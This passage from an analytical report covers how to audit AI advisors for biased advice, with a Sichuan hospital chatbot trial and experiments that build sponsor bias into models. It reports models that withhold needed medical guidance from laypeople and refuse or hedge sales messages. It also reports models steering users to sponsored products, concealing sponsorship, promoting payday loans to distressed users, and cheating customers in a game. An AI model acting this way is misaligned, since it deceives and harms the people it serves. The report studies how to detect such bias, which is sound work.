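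### Randomising doctors, then patients

The trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The researchers first divided 179 outpatient physicians at random into 117 "exposed" physicians and 62 "unexposed" ones. Each time an adult booked an online appointment with an exposed physician, the patient had an even chance of receiving a link to the chatbot, with a message encouraging them to use it before the visit. Patients of unexposed physicians never received the link. The chatbot, which a start-up had built on a general-purpose language model, asked patients to describe their symptoms and answered their questions.

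Patients attended 11,666 appointments with exposed physicians. They had access to the chatbot for 5,828 of these and did not for the other 5,838. Both groups saw the same physicians, so a doctor who ordered tests for everybody would raise both groups' testing rates equally.

Hearing a few patients quote the chatbot could have led exposed physicians to order more tests for all their patients, including those without access. Comparing patients with and without access would then have understated the chatbot's effect. To check for this, the researchers compared patients without access who saw exposed physicians with those who saw unexposed physicians, and found no significant difference.

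### Scoring the advice

The chatbot's logs contain 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, each consisting of a patient's message and the chatbot's reply. A program searched every sentence for keywords such as "CT" or "amoxicillin" to find replies that mentioned tests, antibiotics, traditional Chinese medicine or other medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the matching sentences to classify whether each reply recommended the test or treatment and, separately, whether it raised a caution. Two labels suit medical advice better than a single scale from "for" to "against", because the advice often includes both a recommendation and a caution. For example, a reply may suggest a drug for a cough and warn the patient not to take it without a doctor's guidance.

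| Topic | Chatbot mentioned it | Patient mentioned it | Recommended without caution | Recommended with caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 8.5% | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
| Other medicines | 58.9% | 11.4% | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |

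The first two columns of figures are shares of all exchanges, and the other four are shares of the replies that mentioned the topic. The chatbot mentioned tests in 58.2% of replies and recommended them without caution in 94.5% of those, so it recommended tests without caution in 55% of all replies. The same calculation for antibiotics gives 1.4%.

The chatbot usually brought up tests before the patient did, but this is weak evidence that it was pushing patients towards them. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, and a doctor answering them would often mention tests too. Patients may also have asked about antibiotics more often than the table suggests, because some use a colloquial Chinese term for "anti-inflammatory medicine" loosely enough to include antibiotics, and the researchers counted that term under other medicines.

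The coding rules probably make the advice on tests look somewhat firmer than it was. A reply that listed tests and explained what they were for counted as recommending them. So did advice to have a blood count if a fever lasted beyond the third day, which many doctors would give. GPT-4o was also given only the sentences that contained a keyword. If one sentence suggested a CT scan and the next warned about radiation without naming the scan, GPT-4o would have missed the warning. Warnings about drugs could be missed in the same way.

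Chen and colleagues checked that the process was repeatable by running 100 messages through it twice, but they did not report a comparison with human coders. The two runs agreed on 84 to 98% of labels, depending on the model and the question. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with two doctors on a similar task, rating how firmly a chatbot's answer referred the patient to a professional. GPT-4o's agreement with the doctors ranged from a kappa of 0.42 to 0.71, and the doctors' agreement with each other from 0.58 to 0.76. Errors of that size could change the Sichuan percentages considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 94.5% and 7.8%.

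### Six other models

To check whether the tilt was specific to one start-up's product, Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5-plus). They tried two sets of instructions, one describing a pre-visit assistant and the other a medical assistant whom the patient was consulting directly. Under both, every model recommended tests without caution far more often than medicines, in 92 to 99% of mentions compared with 10 to 56%.

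An auditor who used a rival company's model as her reference advisor would have found almost no difference in the advice on tests, because all the models share the same bias. A trial can reveal this bias because the control patients received no advice from this chatbot.

### What changed in the consulting room

The hospital's records show that care moved in the same direction as the advice:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot (95% interval) | Estimated effect of using it |
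|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points (1.1 to 4.3) | +16.1 points |
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points (−5.8 to −3.4) | −26.7 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points (−3.6 to −0.8) | −12.9 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points (−2.7 to −0.3) | −8.9 points |
| Total cost of the visit | 206 yuan | −0.5 yuan (−14.7 to 13.8) | −2.8 yuan |

Total spending did not measurably change, because patients spent less on drugs and apparently more on tests. An auditor who looked only at total spending would have concluded that the chatbot had no effect. The confidence interval for total spending included changes of about 7% in either direction, so a modest rise or fall can't be ruled out.

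Of the users who answered a survey, 81% said they had told their physician about the chatbot, which may be how its advice led to doctors' orders. After the trial, the researchers asked physicians how helpful they found the medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere. Among physicians who answered "very helpful", offering patients the chatbot raised testing by about 9 points, compared with less than 1 point among the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that receptive doctors were probably agreeing to patients' requests. They acknowledge that doctors facing better-informed and less deferential patients may instead have ordered tests to protect themselves from complaints. Doctors who emphasised their own authority showed little increase in testing, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

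### From the offer to the user

The main effects compare all the patients who received the link with all those who did not, whether or not they opened it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. It keeps the two groups alike, but it dilutes the effect, because patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. The effect of the offer is an average over users and non-users:

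effect of offer = 0.171 × effect on users + 0.829 × effect on non-users

If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the last term is zero and the effect on users is 2.7 / 0.171, or about 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 7 to 25.

The trial can't prove that assumption. Patients who never opened the link still received a message urging them to prepare for their visit, which may have led them to ask more questions or consult another AI. If the message alone raised testing by 1 point among non-users, the effect on users would be about 11 points instead of 16.

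The estimate for prescriptions is another reason for doubt. It implies that the chatbot stopped more than a quarter of its users from getting any prescription, although four in five conversations consisted of one question and one reply. Such a large effect from so short an exchange is possible but would be surprising, and some of it may have come from the invitation.

Comparing users directly with non-users would be less reliable than the per-user estimate. Users were younger, more often employed and more often on their first visit. Physicians ordered tests at 28% of patients' first visits during the trial, compared with 23% of all visits, so users might have had more tests even if the chatbot had never mentioned one. The per-user estimate avoids this problem because it relies only on the random offer. But it applies only to the kind of people who open such a link, and we can learn little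 from it about the older patients who ignored the link.

### How the signal fades

The same change looks very different depending on which patients an auditor can compare. The last column below gives the number of visits she would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, if 22% of the comparison group had tests:

| Patients in the comparison | Share who used the chatbot | Rise in testing | Visits needed per group |
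|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 100% | 16 points | 125 |
| Everyone offered the chatbot | 17% | 2.7 points | 3,900 |
| All online patients of exposed physicians | 9% | 1.4 points | 14,000 |
| All online patients in the trial | 6% | 0.9 points | 34,000 |

The chatbot recommended tests without caution in more than half of its replies, but testing among all the online patients rose by less than 1 point. Including the third of outpatients who walked in without an online booking would dilute the effect further. Ordinary billing records don't show who consulted a chatbot, so an auditor relying on them could at best make the comparison in the bottom row.

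Chen and colleagues saw some of this fading in their own data. They compared exposed and unexposed physicians week by week and found no effect in the first week and noisy estimates for several outcomes after that. The gap between the two groups closed as soon as the trial ended.

The chatbot's effect on patients may have lasted longer than its effect on their doctors. From October to December, patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a later visit, although the difference was only marginally significant. If the effect is real, an auditor who switched the same patients from one version of an advisor to another would measure some of the first version's influence while the patients were using the second.

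### Does fear of lawsuits explain the tilt?

Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to developers' fear of liability for bad drug recommendations, but they did not test this explanation experimentally. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), listed diagnostic tests and prescriptions among the primary outcomes, but did not predict a direction for either or mention liability. The team therefore planned to measure the effect on testing, but liability is their interpretation of the result.

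Some evidence supports the interpretation. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, asks them to inform users about medical matters without giving definitive advice, and to add a short disclaimer or a referral to a professional. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of the guidance that models leave out, found that the same model may give a doctor a schedule for tapering off a drug but refuse to give it to a patient. Where safety rules got in the way of needed help, models gave the right guidance 13.1 percentage points less often to laypeople than to physicians. Training has probably made the models cautious with the public, since missing knowledge can't explain that gap.

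But caution with the public could come from a sincere wish to protect patients, who may take the wrong dose without a doctor's supervision. Chen and colleagues say protecting users and protecting the company both discourage drug recommendations, so the logs don't show which motive is responsible. OpenAI's general rule on medical advice doesn't distinguish medicines from tests either, and only its rule on mental health specifically discourages recommending treatments or medication.

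The researchers also argue that if models were simply reflecting medical evidence, their caution about medicines would not vary so much between developers. This argument is reasonable for medicines but doesn't work for tests, on which all six models gave nearly the same advice. The models may have learned that advice from medical writing, which often lists many side effects for drugs but seldom includes warnings about tests such as blood counts.

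Other findings fit the liability explanation poorly. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". A 2022 model included them in 26.3% of its answers to medical questions, but 2025 models did so in only 0.97%. Across all years, disclaimers were rarer in answers about drug safety (2.5%) than in answers about test results (5.2%), whereas a company afraid of being sued over drugs would presumably include them more often in answers about drug safety. But Sharma and colleagues did not count warnings about a particular drug, or advice to see a doctor, which Reis and colleagues found in 97% of answers, so developers may have replaced disclaimers with other kinds of caution.

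UNSW (2025), however, describes tests with simulated patients in which Baidu's ERNIE Bot recommended inappropriate medicines in 57.8% of consultations and unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9%.

Lawsuits could push developers towards tests as well as away from drugs. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a suit filed in July 2026 by a man who says ChatGPT repeatedly told him his symptoms were not serious before he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. Another suit concerns a student who died after ChatGPT gave him information about drug interactions and doses. A developer worried about both cases would want its chatbot to say little about drugs and to send people for tests. The blood clot suit came a year after the Sichuan trial, so it cannot have shaped the chatbot used there, though that chatbot's developers could have foreseen the risk. Chan's *Optimal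 Medical Liability for AI* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such behaviour, in which developers design both the advice and the record of it with future liability in mind.

An auditor would also have to consider a commercial explanation. Unlike the hospitals in the Beijing undercover studies, Chinese public hospitals no longer earn a markup on drugs, but their revenue still depends heavily on how many services they provide. A hospital could therefore benefit financially from offering a chatbot that discourages drugs and encourages tests. Nothing suggests that this hospital influenced the advice, and the six other models, which had no connection to it, showed the same bias. However, the effect on care would have looked the same if the hospital had influenced the advice.

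To separate these explanations, researchers would need an event that changed only developers' legal risk. For example, the liability explanation would be much stronger if a court ruled that developers were not liable for drug advice and their models soon became less cautious about drugs but not about other risky subjects.

### Were the extra tests unnecessary?

The trial shows that the chatbot caused more testing, but not that the extra tests were low-value care. Before the trial, these physicians may have been ordering too few tests. Their visits averaged about nine minutes, and a patient who arrived with a clear account of her symptoms may have given the doctor a good reason to investigate. Some of the missing prescriptions may also have been for drugs that patients needed, although doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics.

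Patients who received the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This could mean their first visit went better. It could also mean they were less satisfied and went elsewhere, since patients with access reported somewhat worse communication with their doctors. The result was only marginally significant, and was no longer even that when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same physician. They do not claim that the chatbot made patients better or worse off overall.

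The test results could help answer the question. Suppose 1,000 patients without access to the chatbot had 220 tests, 66 of them abnormal, and 1,000 patients with access had 247 tests, 69 of them abnormal. The 27 extra tests would have found only 3 more abnormal results, a rate of 11% compared with 30% among patients without access. That would suggest that most of the extra tests were of little use, although a normal result can be valuable when it rules out something dangerous.

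### Randomising access in an audit

An auditor can find out whether an advisor increases or reduces the amount of care patients receive by randomising access to it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so she can measure the advisor's effect without an expert panel or a billing rule to judge whether any particular patient needed a test. She won't learn from this why the advisor has that effect, because the Sichuan figures would be the same whether the cause was liability, medical textbooks or a secret contract with a laboratory.

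To isolate a sponsor's effect, the auditor would have to randomise patients between a sponsored and an unsponsored version of the same advisor. The number of patients she needed would depend heavily on when she assigned them. Suppose the unsponsored version raises testing among users from 22% to 38%, and the sponsored version raises it to 42%. If she assigned patients when she sent the link, and only 17% opened it, the 4-point difference would shrink to 0.7 points among all those sent the link, and she would need about 63,000 patients for each version. If she assigned patients when they opened the chatbot, she would need about 2,400 users for each version.

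The Sichuan hospital has around 600 online bookings a day. If it sent the link to everyone and 17% used it, the smaller trial would take about seven weeks. But the developer would have to supply both versions and keep them identical except for the sponsor's influence.

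## Experiments that build a commercial bias into AI advisors

Few companies would give an auditor sponsored and unsponsored versions of the same advisor, so some researchers have built biased advisors themselves, usually by adding a sponsor to a model's standing instructions. Because they know what the incentive is and which answers it favours, they can check whether a measure detects its effect. Most of these experiments involve shopping or travel rather than medicine.

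### Promoted books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in the US who regularly read eBooks. Each participant chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software randomly picked one in five of the displayed books to promote as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user to one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b).

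| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
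| Hidden persuasion | Same, but told to conceal its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The placement and persuasion chatbots had the same interface, so the 34.4-point gap between them, the contrast Δ, comes from telling the model to persuade. The effect was similar for all five models. An auditor would need only about 32 shoppers with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Hiding the aim made the model less persuasive, so the auditor would then need about 180 shoppers with each version.

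Only 22.3% of the shoppers who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although those who did usually correctly named the books it favored. Labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't consider them when judging the chatbot's arguments.

Every version of the chatbot promoted some books, so the experiments can't show how often people would suspect an unbiased one. An auditor who relied on user complaints would need that false positive rate.

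The transcripts contained much clearer evidence. The persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it almost always praised sponsored books more warmly. But participants' choices were more closely associated with whether it added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones changed people's minds.

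A sponsored medical advisor could do the same by saying little in favour of an MRI and warning about the option of waiting two weeks, so the auditor should score how an advisor describes waiting as well as how often it suggests a scan. However, this evidence can weaken if the advisor conceals its bias. When the researchers told the model to hide its aim, the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 percentage points to 8.

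The experiments did not show that the steered shoppers were worse off. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5 percentage points fewer kept them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) stresses the difference between changing someone's choice and measurably harming them.

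### Flights, homework help and payday loans

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant. The standing instructions encouraged, but did not order, the model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

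Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time (range 17% to 81%) and the OpenAI models 53%. The main finding holds for a largely different set of models.

Neither study involved real customers, but the models' answers show what a customer could have noticed. In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Most models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and Wu and colleagues found that the models did not disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a fact-checker would have missed the bias.

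The test closest to medical overuse involved a maths problem. The instructions named three paid study services and told the model to promote them when necessary for the user's benefit. Every model solved the problem itself, so the user didn't need the services, much as a patient with ordinary back pain doesn't need a scan. Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended a service in 47% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. In the replication, the rates ranged from 1% to 100%.

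An inspector who read those instructions might well have approved them, because they told the model to act only for the user's benefit. Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue would have reassured an inspector just as much. Even directly telling a model to serve the customer may not prevent bias. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

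The researchers also tested a harmful product. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions named payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested one, but every other model that Wu and colleagues tested did so at least 60% of the time. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 conversations, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

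Maier and colleagues consider this case an exception to their most hopeful result, arguing that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers. They found that users could almost eliminate the bias towards expensive flights by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This cut the sponsored share from 47% to 1% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. Their argument is plausible, but they tested the request only on flights.

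The payday figures also come from searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against a lender would count as a promotion. The researchers read 30 random replies and put the rate of such errors below 2%. That sample is too small to show this, because even with no errors in 30 replies, the true rate could be about 10%. An error rate that high would not change the study's conclusion.

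A needless scan is more like the loan than the flight, because a patient can't see from a table whether she needs an MRI the way she can see that one ticket costs $600 and another $1,300. Asking the advisor for a comparison might still help by making it mention the option of waiting.

### Who pays more, and who earns more

The customer's wealth affected the models' recommendations much more than the sponsor's commission did. In the replication, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. Wu and colleagues also found that models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well-off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

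A model built to favour a sponsor, but without information about what the sponsor earns from each service, may recommend a cheap scan as strongly as an expensive one. This weakens the check, borrowed from the caesarean study, of whether the bias is strongest where the sponsor earns most. An auditor who finds no relationship between the advisor's recommendations and the sponsor's earnings therefore can't conclude that the advisor is unbiased.

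An auditor who varies the patient's insurance also changes what the patient appears able to afford. If the advisor responds to that apparent wealth, the auditor could mistake this for a response to the sponsor's profit. The switch between two imaging centres avoids this problem because the patient's price stays the same.

### A known bias that nearly disappeared

Maier and colleagues also made mistakes in their first attempt that would have hidden most of the bias. They used another language model to judge the answers, but set its output limit too low for it to reach a verdict. The measured sponsored share was 4.7%, while the original study implied roughly 65% for a comparable model. In another test, the judge read the advisor's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%.

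They caught these errors only because they had published results to compare with. Someone auditing a real medical advisor would have no such results and could mistake a biased product for an unbiased one.

Even with the errors fixed, the result depended on the choice of judge. On the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored share was 47% with one judge, 65% with another and 71% with a third. The original paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of poorer users to whom Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the sponsored flight, with 28% in the text and at least 56% in the table.

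An auditor can guard against such failures with a positive control. She builds a bias of known size into a model she can instruct herself, then scores its answers the same way as the real product's. If the scores don't show the known bias, she has to fix the scoring before she trusts a finding that the product is unbiased.

### TourMart's measure of travel advice

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) proposes a standard way to measure commission-driven advice from online travel agencies. One language model, instructed to maximise commission, plays the agency and writes a message recommending a package of flights and hotel. The comparison message is a fixed template that lists only the package, its price, the commission rate and any extras. Another model plays the traveller, reads the two messages separately and scores each for fit, trust, risk and urgency.

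A formula then decides whether the traveller accepts:

value of package − price + effect of message ≥ traveller's threshold

The effect of the message is a weighted sum of the four scores, multiplied by the traveller's budget and capped at 5% of that budget. For a traveller with $2,000 to spend, the highest score for fit adds $60, and the whole message can add at most $100.

TourMart's measure is the acceptance rate after the sales message minus the rate after the template, for the same travellers and packages. With the model Qwen-14B as the reader, the sales message changed 12 of 143 decisions in the agency's favour and 1 against it, a net effect of 7.7 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the effect was 3.5 points and not statistically significant, but in a larger sample of 270 it was 3.0 points and significant.

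Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would mislead readers, because the test deliberately included only travellers who were close to accepting or rejecting the package. Travellers with firm preferences would have ignored the message, so the effect across all sessions would be smaller. All the travellers were simulated, so nobody could have noticed the bias.

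TourMart checks the model that writes the messages for failures that could be mistaken for honesty or bias. The model behind the main results refused or hedged in 55.9% of its messages, far above the audit's limit of 20%. The measured effect is therefore a poor guide to what a competent salesperson would achieve. Another model wrote messages of about six words and included internal code numbers in more than 80% of them.

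On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the package fitted the traveller, the Llama reader gave the supposedly neutral template an average score of 0.60, while the Qwen reader gave it 0.01. When Liu increased the weight of the message in the formula, the Llama traveller accepted every package after reading the template alone. The sales message then could not raise acceptance any further, so a biased agency would have looked unbiased.

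A bare template is also a poor reference advisor, because any well-written message might persuade more travellers than a list of prices, even if its author earned no commission. A fairer comparison would use the same model instructed to serve the traveller. Liu's simulation included that version, but the main comparison did not use it.

TourMart also holds the package fixed, so it misses any bias in which package the agency recommends. A medical version would measure how persuasively an advisor described an MRI, but not its decision to bring up the MRI, which is usually the main concern with overuse.

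### AI experts that diagnose, treat and charge

Economists have also tested AI models in a game based on credence goods, in which the expert both recommends and sells the treatment. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert. Each customer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem and does not know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves only the small problem, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. The customer receives 10 points if the treatment works and nothing if it fails, and pays either way. Four experts post their prices, and each customer either picks an expert or stays out of the market and keeps 1.6 points.

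The expert can cheat by overtreating (giving the expensive treatment for a small problem), undertreating (giving the cheap one for a big problem) or overcharging (giving the cheap one and billing for the expensive one). Erlei varied the expert's objective and the rules of the market:

| Rule | Maximise own earnings | Be fair to both sides | Maximise joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Undertreats and overcharges | Mostly honest | Mostly honest |
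| Bill must match treatment | Undertreats | Undertreats about half of big problems | Honest |
| Treatment must solve the problem | Overcharges | Honest | Overcharges |

The model also cheated when it was given no objective. It may have treated the task as a game to win, because the instructions used only the labels "Player A" and "Player B". Human experts in the same game were more honest, though about 30% planned to cheat at least one customer.

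Overtreatment is rare here because it is seldom the most profitable option. Suppose a customer has a small problem, and the expert charges 3 points for the cheap treatment, which costs the expert 2, and 7 for the expensive one, which costs 6. Overtreating earns 7 − 6 = 1 point, but overcharging, which means providing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one, earns 7 − 2 = 5. If the bill has to match the treatment, honest treatment also earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the expert gains nothing by overtreating unless they raise the higher price to 8 or more.

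A chatbot that earns a referral fee bears none of the cost of an MRI, and the imaging centre normally has to perform the scan to get paid. Overtreatment would therefore be profitable much more reliably than in the game, so the low rates of overtreatment in the game are no reason to expect low rates in medicine.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran a similar game with GPT-5.1, including a 16-round version. Overtreatment rose substantially when they told the expert to care about fairness, possibly because overtreatment can make the payoffs more equal. If the prices are 3 and 8, honest treatment of a small problem leaves the customer with 7 points and the expert with 1. Overtreatment leaves each of them with 2, which halves their combined total.

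An auditor who took overtreatment as proof of greed would have judged the fair-minded expert greedy. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds also often increased overtreatment and reduced undertreatment and overcharging. These small effects resemble defensive caution.

The liability rule, which requires the expert to solve the problem, greatly increased trust. In Erlei's simulations with AI customers, all customers approached an expert under the rule and none did without it. With no rules, human customers approached AI experts 44 to 50% of the time and human experts 66% of the time. Under liability, they approached both about 78% of the time.

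But liability did not make the experts honest about price. It also allows overtreatment, since the expensive treatment always works. Medical liability has a similar gap when it covers a missed tumour but not a needless scan.

Disclosure worked better than it did for books in a further experiment, where human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. When customers could see that objective, they favoured AI experts that maximised joint earnings, and the market became much more efficient. These gains disappeared when the objective was hidden. A "Sponsored" label only identifies a paid promotion, whereas these customers learned how the expert would decide and could go elsewhere. They also knew that the disclosure was true, while a patient reading a company's description of its chatbot doesn't know whether it is accurate.

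The customers in these games were not much better at detecting fraud than the book buyers. In the 16-round version, AI customers focused on price levels, overlooked the profit margins that would have shown them when an expert had a reason to cheat, and kept buying from experts that defrauded them.

### From a favoured brand to more care

Flathers and colleagues cite recent research showing that a model's advice on treating depression can change even when its weights (the numbers that training produces) and prompt stay the same. An auditor who has confirmed that a model's weights and prompt are unchanged therefore can't assume that its advice is unchanged too. She has to rerun her test patients on both the model and a frozen reference advisor. A change from one depression treatment to another would not in itself be overuse.

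Most of the planted biases favoured a brand or a seller, which makes them fairly easy to find because the auditor can search for a name. If she chooses the sponsor at random, she also knows how often an unbiased advisor should recommend it, which was one time in five in the book experiments. A bias towards more care is harder to find because there is no name to search for, and unsponsored models already recommend a good deal of extra care, by amounts that vary with the model and the question.

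The bias can also be small for each service but spread across many. Suppose a hospital profits from ten tests. A neutral advisor suggests each test to 20% of patients, and the hospital's advisor suggests each to 21%. An auditor who examined one test at a time would need about 25,600 conversations with each advisor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she counted all ten tests together, she would be comparing averages of 2.0 and 2.1 tests per patient, and about 2,600 conversations with each advisor would be enough. She would need more if the advisors tended to suggest several tests at once, because this calculation assumes that they suggest each test independently.

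If a sponsor sells only one of the ten tests, including the other nine in the analysis would mostly add noise. The auditor may not know what the sponsor sells, so before she starts, she should plan to analyze the tests both separately and together.

The experiments also show how models behave when someone gives them a commercial aim, but they don't measure how often companies do this. The financial incentive is growing. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), ChatGPT's advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. But *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) cites an audit that found ChatGPT's ads were below its answers and separate from them.

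One study looked for ads in the online tools that AI agents use to search for and compare products. Only 0.57% of 101,363 openly accessible servers showed evidence of ads. Where ads appeared, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. A medical advisor that used such a tool to look up clinics could pass on a paid result even if its developer had no sponsor. An auditor who tested the model without its tools would miss such a result.

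### The missing validation study

None of these experiments built a bias towards unnecessary care into an advisor and then tried to detect it with measures of low-value care. They therefore can't show whether billing rules or expert ratings would detect such a bias, or how often those measures would wrongly flag an unbiased advisor. Salvi and colleagues name health among the areas that future studies should cover.

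Researchers could run such a study with written patient cases instead of real patients. They could make many copies of one advisor, leave some unchanged, tell others to favour a sponsor's scans with varying strength, and make a third group more cautious without a sponsor. A separate team would receive the copies in random order, without knowing which was which, and try to identify the sponsored ones from their answers to the cases.

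The cautious copies matter most, and the researchers should adjust them until they suggest as many needless scans as the sponsored copies. If a measure flags both groups equally often, it detects overuse but can't identify steering. A measure that compares the sponsor's imaging centre with a rival's should flag only the sponsored group.

The researchers would first have to confirm that each planted bias affected the model's recommendations, using cases that the auditing team would not see. GPT-5.1, for example, never promoted the study services despite its instructions. An auditing team that found no bias in such a copy would be correct.

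To test billing rules, the researchers could turn each recommended scan into a simulated insurance claim with only the details that real claims include. They would know whether each patient needed the scan, so they could calculate the rules' sensitivity and specificity without reading charts. This would test the rules under good conditions, because every patient would follow the advice and no doctor would intervene.

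The study would need a fair number of honest copies to measure the false positive rate. If the team examined 20 and accused none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 and no false accusations, the upper limit would be about 5%. The copies should also differ in wording, model and degree of caution, because 60 nearly identical advisors would provide little more evidence than one.

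## The methods compared on one biased advisor

Suppose a chain of imaging centres sponsors an AI advisor. In grey-zone cases, such as six weeks of back pain with some tingling down one leg, the advisor suggests an MRI 25% of the time. Its reference advisor, the same model without the sponsor, suggests one 20% of the time. All figures for this advisor are illustrative. We use them to compare every method on the same bias, which no published study has done.

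An expert panel would rate the scan uncertain in all of these cases, so it couldn't fault either version. Detecting the bias therefore requires comparing how often the two versions suggest a scan.

### Three sample sizes

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues set out the usual formula for comparing two proportions in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026):

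n per advisor = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two advisors' true rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% significance level, so an auditor comparing two identical advisors would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, so she would miss a real difference of the assumed size 20% of the time.

If she can tell without error whether a reply suggests a scan, she needs about 1,090 independent cases for each advisor (7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.05²).

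Now suppose she uses an AI judge that detects suggested scans, whether or not the patient needs them, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. For the sponsored advisor, the judge flags 60% of the 25% of cases with a suggested scan and 10% of the remaining 75%, or 22.5% of all cases. For the reference advisor, it flags 20%. The measured gap is half the true one, and she needs about 4,200 cases per advisor.

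A sensitivity of 60% may be realistic even for such a simple task. When Liu and colleagues had three small models judge whether medical answers suggested tests or specialists, each pair of models agreed on 96 to 98% of the answers, mostly because all three labelled nearly every answer "no". Kappa was zero for two of the three pairs. A stronger judge should do better than these small models.

For care records, suppose a hospital offers each patient one of the two versions of the advisor, and 17% use it, as in the Sichuan trial. Also assume that every user follows the advice and that 20% of non-users in each group have a scan. The true scan rates are then 20.85% and 20%, a gap of 0.85 percentage points. If the auditor counts scans with a billing rule that has the same error rates as the judge, the measured gap is also half the true one.

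| What the auditor examines | Sponsored | Reference | Gap (points) | Needed per advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, scored without error | 25.0% | 20.0% | 5.0 | 1,090 cases |
| Replies, scored by the AI judge | 22.5% | 20.0% | 2.5 | 4,200 cases |
| Records of everyone offered the advisor | 20.43% | 20.00% | 0.43 | 140,000 patients |

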